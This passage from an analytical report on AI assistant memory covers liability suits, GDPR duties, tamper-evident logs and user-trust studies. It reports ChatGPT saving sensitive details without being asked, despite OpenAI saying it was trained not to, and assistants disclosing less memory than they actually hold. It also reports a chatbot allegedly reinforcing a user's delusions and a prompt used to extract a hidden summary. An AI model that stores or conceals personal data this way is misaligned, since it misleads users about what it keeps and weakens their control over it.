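| $10,000 for each of 2 million users | $20 billion | 2.3% |

The last outcome would hurt any company, but a court might not count each user as a violation or impose the maximum penalty. OpenAI could also reduce the risk by changing its advertising, warnings and age checks, which would probably lose it less business than restricting memory for everyone.

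Memory is an even less likely target because it is hard to prove that it caused the harm. The Raines blame a combination of features, and OpenAI blames Adam's earlier history and his use of the product. Even a jury that accepted the whole complaint might not say how much of the harm came from memory. The allergy case would be easier to prove if somebody had kept the earlier versions of the note.

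### When the risk falls on someone else

Business customers often agree to limits on what a vendor owes them. Suppose the office-fitting company pays $6,000 a year for its agents under a contract that caps damages at one year's fees. If a bad shared note costs it $50,000, it bears at least $44,000 itself. The vendor therefore has little reason to restrict the memory. The customer has a strong reason to make the store read-only, but it will do so only if it understands the risk and the vendor offers that setting.

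Contracts are less effective at limiting a company's liability to people who get hurt. OpenAI relies on its terms of service in Raine, and the court has not yet decided how much they matter. The EU directive bars companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

An AI company's liability can also extend to people who never accepted its terms. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. Both estates have sued OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state case brought by his mother's. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths.

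If such suits succeed, companies will have to pay for some harm to outsiders, but they will still be able to ignore most financial harm. Mondaq cites a New York case in which a federal court dismissed claims about gambling addiction because state law required a physical injury. Supplier Y would face a similar obstacle if it sued over orders it lost because of a note in an assistant's memory.

### How liability could weaken protection

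An assistant that remembers a user's mention of suicide can respond more carefully to an ambiguous question a week later. If the company stops it from saving such remarks, the assistant may treat the question as harmless. Making the memory read-only would have the same effect, unless a separate safety system could still record them.

Lawsuits could encourage companies to record less. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, the Raines use Adam's stored age and his remark about a lifeline as evidence of what information OpenAI's systems had about him. A cautious lawyer might conclude that an assistant without such notes is easier to defend. A company that followed this advice would reduce its legal risk but might make its users less safe. Courts could discourage this by also holding companies responsible for failing to notice obvious and repeated warning signs, whether or not the companies saved them.

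A better response would be to test how assistants behave after long use. According to OpenAI figures cited by the Raines, GPT-4o responded safely to requests for self-harm instructions every time in single-prompt tests but only 73.5% of the time in longer dialogues. These tests concerned conversation length rather than memory, but a test that always starts with an empty memory could miss similar problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

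### What OpenAI changed after the suits

The clearest change to memory came in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, when OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents turn memory off. The timing suggests that the suit, or the publicity around it, had some influence. The Raines call the controls cosmetic because parents have to find and activate them.

OpenAI expanded memory for adults while the suits were pending. It began releasing Dreaming V3 three days after Florida sued. It had presumably planned the release long before that, but the Raine case was already nine months old when the release began.

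OpenAI has also loosened a safeguard that it tightened over mental health concerns. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines filed their suit, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution, which had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said OpenAI now had new tools and could safely relax most of the restrictions.

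## Privacy law and assistant memory

Unlike liability law, privacy law applies as soon as an assistant saves a note about a person. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports limits on what an assistant may save, because it discourages companies from storing more than they need. But it also undercuts write restrictions by letting people demand that a company correct or delete notes about them, which is impossible if nobody can change the memory. European rules probably delayed one ChatGPT memory feature by four weeks and changed its default setting, but there is little sign that they changed its design.

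### What the GDPR requires of a memory

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and the UK kept a similar law after leaving the EU. A company that breaks the GDPR's main principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Purely personal and household activities are exempt. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to plan family dinners therefore has no duties under the GDPR, but a company that offers an assistant to the public does.

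Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, point out that a company can usually search saved notes, much as it can search a customer database. The company would therefore struggle to argue that it cannot find a particular note. That argument is more plausible for facts stored in a model's parameters.

The table applies five of the GDPR's principles to three kinds of memory.

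| Principle | Self-edited memory | Human-curated memory | Append-only memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation: use data only for the stated purpose or a compatible one | The agent may carry a note from one task into another | The approver can limit a note to one task | Nobody can narrow a note after the agent saves it |
| Data minimisation: hold only what the purpose requires | The agent decides what is necessary | The approver can reject needless notes, but has to read them first | Needless notes accumulate |
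| Accuracy: keep data correct and up to date | Updates are quick, but rewriting can add errors | The approver may catch errors, but notes go stale between reviews | Errors stay beside their corrections |
| Storage limitation: keep data no longer than necessary | The agent can delete old notes, or keep them indefinitely | Someone has to review old entries | Any deletion date breaks the design |
| Protection by design and by default: build these safeguards in from the start | The system needs limits on what the agent saves | Approval is one possible safeguard | The system needs a separate way to delete |

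Purpose limitation is hard to apply to an assistant that helps with almost any task. *AI Agents and Memory*, from the think tank New America, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. When the user later applies for disability accommodations, the assistant brings up the earlier request, unasked, to recommend insurance coverage. New America argues that agents combine data so freely that companies can hardly define in advance the purposes it will be used for.

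In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, advises organisations to separate at least the memories that serve different purposes, so that a password supplied for one task is not available in another. However, an assistant with separate memories cannot use what it learned in one area to help in another. ChatGPT's project-only memory involves the same trade-off, but only for users who choose it.

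The accuracy principle can support arguments both for and against letting assistants edit their own memory. A read-only note that still gives last year's address is a legal problem as well as a practical one. OpenAI presented its latest memory system as a remedy for stale and incorrect memories, so it could cite the principle to defend constant rewriting. But in the experiments described earlier, repeated rewriting made correct notes wrong.

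Another of those findings is that agents often do best with the raw record, but keeping that record conflicts with storage limitation and minimisation. A personal assistant's transcripts would contain many details that a short note leaves out, including remarks about other people. But if a company deletes the transcript and keeps only the note, it may have nothing to check the note against. It could keep the few words from the transcript that support each note, and delete them on the same date as the note.

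### A note about the wrong person's health

Suppose Elena, who lives in Madrid, asks an assistant what someone with type 2 diabetes can eat at a wedding. She is asking for her father. The assistant saves "user has type 2 diabetes" and starts suggesting sugar-free recipes. Months later, it might tick the diabetes box when it helps her with an insurance form. Loomba and Leong give a similar example, in which a user asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend and the system infers that the user no longer has a gluten allergy.

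The GDPR gives health data extra protection. A company usually needs a person's explicit consent to hold it, and Elena's general agreement to personalised answers might not be enough. The correct note, "user's father has type 2 diabetes", raises a different problem, because it is health data about a man who may never have used the assistant. The safest choice under the minimisation principle would be to answer the question and save nothing.

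Elena first asks for a copy of the data the company holds about her, which it must normally provide within a month. The copy must include what the assistant inferred as well as what she typed. If the assistant edits its own memory, the company can supply the current note but may have no earlier versions to show how it arose. A summary page might not fully answer her request, since OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's summary can omit details. When ChatGPT began using past chats in April 2025, users could not view or selectively delete what it had derived from them, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025).

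Human-curated memory makes access easier because it consists of separate entries, though the company must also search any drafts it still stores. Elena gets the fullest answer from append-only memory, including the date of the mistaken note.

Elena then asks the company to correct the note. The company can replace it at once, but if the agent edits its own memory, it may reread the wedding question during its next consolidation pass and make the same mistake. The correction will last only if the system stops the agent from overriding it, so Elena's right to correct the note gives the company a reason to add a write restriction that locks entries users have corrected.

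If Elena approves her own notes, she will probably catch the mistake before it takes effect. An employee approving them would have to read her health data, and would also need to read the conversation to tell that the note is wrong, so human review can improve accuracy but reduce her privacy.

If an assistant's append-only memory wrongly records that a woman has diabetes, the company can only add a second entry that contradicts the first, saying that her father has it and she does not. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) advises that stored information be up to date and free of contradictions, particularly if an agent will use it to draw conclusions about people. To meet that standard, the system would have to hide the first entry from the agent.

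Finally, Elena asks the company to erase everything about the condition. With self-edited memory, the company must find the note, the original chat and anything the assistant inferred from them, such as "prefers low-sugar recipes". Human-curated memory may contain fewer derived notes, but the company must also clear the approval queue. Strict append-only memory does not allow the deletion.

After a user deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can use some context in rare, high-risk situations.

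California's privacy law would also help with the mistaken diagnosis. Loomba and Leong explain that it gives people a right to correct their data and treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. So a company could not refuse to correct the diagnosis on the grounds that Elena never said she had diabetes.

### Append-only memory and the right to erasure

A person can invoke the right to erasure when, for example, the company no longer needs the data, had no lawful ground to hold it, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The company can refuse if EU or member-state law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. A bank might therefore have to keep a record of a client's order, though an American record-keeping rule alone would not be enough to justify refusal. Neither exception is likely to cover an assistant's note about wedding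 food.

If the memory is strictly append-only, the company could comply only by destroying the whole store, including notes Elena wants to keep. Blockchains, which are shared ledgers that are hard to alter, raise the same problem. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles.

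One solution is to let the company redact entries in an append-only store, as Anthropic's stores allow for old versions. An authorised person could then remove Elena's note, but the agent would still be unable to rewrite its history.

Redaction is harder when a log is built to reveal tampering. Such a log often gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

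hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. If the company erases xᵢ, nobody can recalculate hᵢ, so a lawful deletion looks the same as tampering. The company can avoid this by first making a separate fingerprint of the text and a random number rᵢ, then using that fingerprint in the chain:

cᵢ = H(rᵢ, xᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

To erase the note, the company deletes its text xᵢ and the random number rᵢ but keeps the fingerprint cᵢ, so an auditor can still check the chain. Notes are short and easy to guess, so without the random number, anyone with access to the log could calculate the fingerprint of "user has type 2 diabetes" and see whether it matched cᵢ.

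Another solution is to encrypt each note with its own key and store the keys outside the log. When the company deletes a key, the matching note becomes unreadable. This is particularly useful for backups that the company cannot easily edit. A single key for each user would be simpler, but deleting Elena's key would make all her notes unreadable. Separate keys need little space. At 32 bytes each, 1,000 keys take up 32 kilobytes.

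Deleting an encryption key does not remove readable copies of the text elsewhere, such as in a search index or in a note based on the original. It also fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key. The GDPR does not define erasure, so a company that relied on this method might have to convince a regulator that nobody could recover the text.

Both methods let someone destroy evidence. A company facing a lawsuit over a bad note could delete the note's key and claim that a privacy request required it. The log should record who ordered each deletion, when, and on what grounds, without repeating the deleted text. A broker would also have to store SEC-required trading records separately from notes it may have to erase.

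### What regulators have said about agent memory

The AEPD's February 2026 guidance covers organisations that process personal data with agents and excludes domestic use. It treats an agent like any other means of doing a job. If an agent books an employee's business trip, for instance, the privacy analysis starts with the same questions as if an office assistant or a travel agency had booked it.

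The AEPD's guidance lists four weaknesses of agent memory: an agent may save irrelevant information, rely on poor or contradictory context, keep data too long, or act on entries that somebody has manipulated. Its measures for controlling memory include separate compartments, filtering, strict retention periods and switching off storage. An organisation could adopt all of these and still let an agent edit its notes without approval.

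AEPD treats activity logs as a second kind of memory. They let an organisation trace what an agent did, but logging can become surveillance of the agent's users. If one model serves several departments, its logs may collect customer-related prompts from every department. An audit log that helps people supervise self-edited memory therefore needs its own limits on access and retention. AEPD expects organisations to design the whole system so that people can exercise their rights, including access, correction and erasure.

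The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has been more tentative. Its *Tech futures* report on agents offers "early thoughts" and four scenarios for the next two to five years. It came out in January 2026 and states that it is not guidance, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the report warns of attackers inserting false information into an agent's memory, and that organisations remain responsible for data protection however autonomous their agents are.

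Another law firm, Howes Percival, warns that agents make purpose limitation and minimisation harder to apply, but adds that a 2025 law relaxed some British restrictions on automated decisions.

### ChatGPT's memory in Europe

ChatGPT is a practical test of whether European law changes how companies build memory. In the table, "Europe" means the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland. The dates come from Neowin and OpenAI's release notes.

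| Date | Elsewhere | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2025 | ChatGPT starts to draw on past chats for Plus and Pro users, automatically if they have memory on | Not available |
| May 8, 2025 | No change | Available to Plus and Pro users, but off until they enable it |
| June 3, 2025 | Free users with memory on start to get a lighter version automatically | Free users see a prompt to enable it, or can do so in settings |
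| June 4, 2026 | Dreaming V3 starts to reach Plus and Pro users in the United States, with other countries to follow | No release date in OpenAI's notes up to October 30 |

Paying users in Europe waited four weeks in 2025 for ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and then had to opt in. Maginative's *ChatGPT Can Now Remember Your Past Conversations* reported that the excluded countries required additional regulatory review, but did not name a law. The opt-in fits the GDPR, which requires companies to limit data use by default and does not treat silence as consent.

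There is no similar evidence that the design changed. OpenAI's notes on the European release mention the switch but no extra way to inspect or delete what ChatGPT had inferred. Europeans who turned the feature on apparently got the same version as Americans.

The default can still make a large difference. Suppose 15 in every 100 users change a default setting. Then 85 will have memory if it is on by default, but only 15 will if it is off. A prompt like the one for free users would probably raise the second number, because people can accept it without searching through their settings.

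The 2026 release of Dreaming V3 is weaker evidence that privacy law had an effect. Every country outside the United States had to wait for it, including those with looser privacy laws, and OpenAI did not explain the order in its release notes. On June 12 the company said the update was still reaching new plans and countries. It did not say in the notes when Europeans got the new system or whether they had to opt in.

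A related feature, Computer History, suggests that European availability depends more on a feature's default setting than on its basic design. Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer to what a user has done in other apps and on websites, launched outside Europe on August 13, 2026, and became available to Pro users in Europe a week later. It was already off by default everywhere, so OpenAI did not need a different default for Europe. But regional delays can have other causes. OpenAI also held back public publishing of websites made with ChatGPT, which raises different legal questions.

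The GDPR may have influenced ChatGPT's design in ways that these dates don't show. It may be part of the reason that OpenAI gave users a list of sources for personalised answers and a summary they could correct in 2026, since these features help users access and correct their data. However, American users got the summary first, which would be odd if European law were the main reason for it.

As with the brokers' record-keeping rules, whether a company complies with the GDPR may depend on the expected fine. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion loses €20 million a year by keeping its assistant's memory off by default in Europe. If breaking the rules would bring the maximum fine of €400 million, keeping memory off by default saves money when the yearly chance of a fine is above 5%. If the fine were €40 million, the chance would have to be above 50%.

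Building, testing and maintaining a separate memory system for Europe would cost a company much more than changing the default setting there. Unless a regulator objects to the design itself, the company will probably change the default and keep the same memory system.

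## Users' distrust of memory they cannot see

Even where privacy law lets an assistant save notes freely, a company has a reason to limit them if distrustful users would otherwise leave. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, most users said they worry about what happens to their data, but there is little sign that people leave an assistant because of its memory. OpenAI has responded to complaints mainly by letting users see memory, keep parts of it separate or switch it off, while ChatGPT still decides what to save.

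### How much ChatGPT saved unasked

Two research teams have examined memories from ChatGPT histories that users donated. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and used the GDPR's right of access to get their records. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed the exported histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through a similar site, Clickworker.

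Both teams counted a memory as requested if the user's last message before ChatGPT saved it contained a phrase such as "remember" or "note that".

| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Users with saved memories | 65 of 80 | 766 of 1,057 |
| Memory updates | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Saved without a detected request | 96% | 95% |
| Languages of the listed search words | English | English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu |

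Searching for words can overcount or undercount requests. "Store these results in a table" could count as a request for a memory, while an English word list would miss a request in Italian. In the smaller study, 30 of the 65 users mainly used languages other than English. But even if Dash and colleagues missed as many requests as they found, ChatGPT still saved about 92% of the memories unasked. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, had GPT-5 label 12,112 memories, apparently from the same donations that Zaman and Hoque used, and found signs of a request in 0.6% of them.

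Users may not mind automatic saving. Garimella found that about 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. But one contained the username and password for a student's database, and more than a quarter of the users had memories that identified other people, such as their children or colleagues.

Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of memories and psychological information in 52%. One memory recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But the psychological category is broad, and 73% of the memories in it recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. GPT-4o labelled the memories, and its labels matched those of human annotators 74% of the time for personal data and 93% for psychological information.

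The health figures in the larger study should be interpreted with similar care. Zaman and Hoque counted 41% of updates as health disclosures but gave only 18% a risk score above "no risk". Most of the disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation.

According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the phrase "You're in control" appears five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory. Zaman and Hoque argue that their results contradict this description. However, the documentation also stated that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice. Users' control was mainly the ability to delete a note afterwards or turn memory off.

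OpenAI's practice differed more clearly from its description with sensitive information. The company said it had trained ChatGPT not to save such details unless the user asked. Yet 7% of the memories in Dash and colleagues' study, or about 140, contained data that the GDPR specially protects, most often about health. The researchers detected only 84 requests to save anything, so ChatGPT probably saved many of these details without being asked.

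### What users object to

The software developer Simon Willison objected to ChatGPT's use of past chats soon after it began in April 2025, in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025). When he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives. Its explanation was that he had mentioned the town before. He also had to repeat a test of whether a model could tell where a photo was taken, because ChatGPT already had his location from earlier chats.

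Under the old system, Willison could read every note and delete the unhelpful ones. He wrote that the new system "removes that control completely". He used a prompt to extract the hidden summary, which covered his software interests, his fondness for pelicans and the average length of his messages. He admitted that ChatGPT's selection was good. He was reluctant to turn the feature off because he wanted to see what ordinary users saw.

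In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 American users who had wanted an AI to forget something. The researchers give the example of someone who doesn't mind an assistant remembering that they work in technology but doesn't want it to remember that they are looking for another job. Some participants had deleted information and still doubted that it was gone. Others did nothing because they didn't know what would work. The study recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it cannot show how common that wish is.

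People who use chatbots as companions can encounter unwelcome memories frequently. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user reported bad experiences with memory every three or four days. Another described a subtler use of memory, in which a role-play character repeated a familiar gesture without mentioning that it had happened before.

Only some of these complaints support a write restriction. A user who wants to hide a job search needs the assistant not to save it. Willison mostly objected to details turning up in unrelated work, which a company can prevent by keeping memories separate. A write restriction could make the problem worse for users who complain of stale notes.

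### Worry, knowledge and behaviour

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained models on their chats.

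People who knew the answer used an average of 0.34 more protective tools out of five, such as temporary chats and memory controls, after accounting for their level of concern and other factors. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves mainly because they lack information, but people who want protection may also be more likely to look up the policy.

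Zou also asked participants to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy features. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their chats out of training. The experiment did not include memory, but the dislike of human review suggests that users would resent having a company's staff approve notes about them. For personal assistants, human-curated memory probably has to mean that users approve their own notes.

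Some people don't know there is anything to approve. Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese users about ChatGPT's memory for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025). Some thought the memory lasted only one conversation, and others thought it involved retraining the model. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), one participant learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories. Another said they might share more personal information if they had more control, which would give companies a commercial reason to offer that control.

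Users may also object less to chatbots using their chat history than to chatbots using other personal data. In a survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 72.7% of respondents were concerned about AI misusing personal information. Respondents were still willing to give chatbots access to their chat history in exchange for more personalized answers, but not to their email, search history or devices.

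None of these studies reports how many users turn memory off, review it, or choose an assistant because of it. Zou counted memory controls among the protective tools but gave no separate figure for them. About 28% of Zaman and Hoque's participants had no saved memories, and the researchers suggest that some had turned memory off. But ChatGPT may have found nothing to save from the others' chats, and the 28% leaves out anyone who turned memory off later, because their history would still contain old entries.

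Use of ChatGPT has grown despite the worry. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* reports that 34% of American adults used it in 2025 and 44% in February 2026, though the question's wording changed. In a survey of 1,500 people for F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), 84% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots and still used them every week. F-Secure sells security software, so it has an interest in finding that customers are worried.

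People change assistants, but apparently not to get a more open memory. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, the share of recent American users of generative AI who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July 2026. Gemini gained 6.8 points and Microsoft Copilot 3.

During part of that period, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested how much of their memory five assistants showed users. They entered details about invented people into free accounts through ordinary chats, then compared the visible memory with the answers to direct questions, such as whether the assistant remembered the user's age. ChatGPT's memory page showed 40% of the details, while direct questions revealed 71%. Gemini and Copilot showed none, but revealed 30% and 35% when asked. The two assistants that gained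 users were therefore less open about memory than ChatGPT, so other qualities must have mattered more to the people who switched. The test used only two invented people, so the gap is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Why hidden notes cost a company little

Users' distrust puts pressure on a company only if they can tell which assistants deserve distrust. In a 2006 paper, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why competition may not expose a product's hidden costs. A hotel can advertise a cheap room and charge heavily for extras that some guests overlook. An honest rival could advertise to warn those guests, but they could then book the cheap room anyway and avoid the extras, so the rival may pay for the advertisement without gaining a customer.

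Memory raises a similar problem, except that users unknowingly lose privacy or get a worse answer instead of paying a hidden fee. Suppose a rival whose assistant asks before saving anything runs advertisements about ChatGPT's automatic notes. Users persuaded by these advertisements can stay with ChatGPT and turn its memory off. The comparison is not exact, because they would also lose the benefits of memory, and some might prefer an assistant that remembers only what they approve.

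Users may also fail to notice when a hidden note has affected a response. Willison could see the sign in his picture, but somebody who got poor career advice because of a mistaken note would probably blame the model, if they noticed a problem at all.

Let a be the share of users who understand how the assistant saves notes, l the share of those users who would leave because of it, and c the share of all users who would leave if they had to approve each note. If every user is worth the same to the company, requiring approval keeps more business when

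al > c.

In the earlier model, the business lost to distrust (al) is part of k, and the business lost to inconvenience (c) is part of s. Suppose 10% of users understand how the assistant saves notes and a fifth of them would leave, so the company loses 2% of its users. If approval prompts would drive away 3%, the company does better without them. If publicity raises awareness to 20%, the company loses 4% to distrust and the prompts become worthwhile. But if an off switch persuades half of those who would have left to stay, the loss falls back to 2%. The switch protects informed users while letting the company keep saving notes about everyone else.

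### What exposure has changed

OpenAI has still made some changes that its critics wanted, possibly in response to public complaints. Willison asked for memory that stayed within a project, and three months later OpenAI released what he called "exactly that". In 2026 it added the readable summary. Companies can also benefit from openness. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users thought less of a chatbot with memory when they could not see what it remembered, and more of it when they could.

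However, the summary is less detailed than the old list, and OpenAI says the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Zaman and Hoque report that the new system does not show users separate entries by default and that, as far as they know, data exports no longer include them. If so, outside researchers cannot repeat either study of donated memories on the new system, even though it rewrites memory more freely than the old one.

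These changes also leave ChatGPT to make most decisions about what to save. Temporary chats prevent saving, but users have to choose one before they start, which doesn't help someone who reveals more than they intended halfway through an ordinary chat.

Xu and colleagues built a system called FENCE to deal with this problem. By default, FENCE protects 15 categories of information, such as health, finances and romantic relationships, and users can choose which ones stay protected. A model checks each conversation, and if it finds a protected topic, the system keeps the whole conversation out of memory. The user can override this for a particular conversation. FENCE is a write restriction, but it doesn't require anyone to approve individual notes.

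Fifteen people tried FENCE and a version that let them manage memories only after the assistant had saved them. They described FENCE as easier to use, clearer and more trustworthy. But the participants used invented scenarios in a single session of about an hour, and all of them had previously wanted an AI to forget something. They also had no chance to discover what they would miss, such as a favourite recipe that FENCE would keep out of memory because they mentioned it during a chat about their divorce.

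A standing rule like this should drive away fewer customers than approval prompts, because users set it only once. That makes it a more realistic restriction for a consumer assistant, though the researchers did not test whether anyone would pay for it or switch assistants to get it.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that people will pay for protection when they can be sure of it. Participants were willing to pay for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and those who liked personalised AI were willing to overpay. The experiment did not involve memory, and a company would find it harder to prove that its assistant saves only what users allow. A summary written by the same assistant would not be enough proof, so independent auditors would need access to the stored notes.
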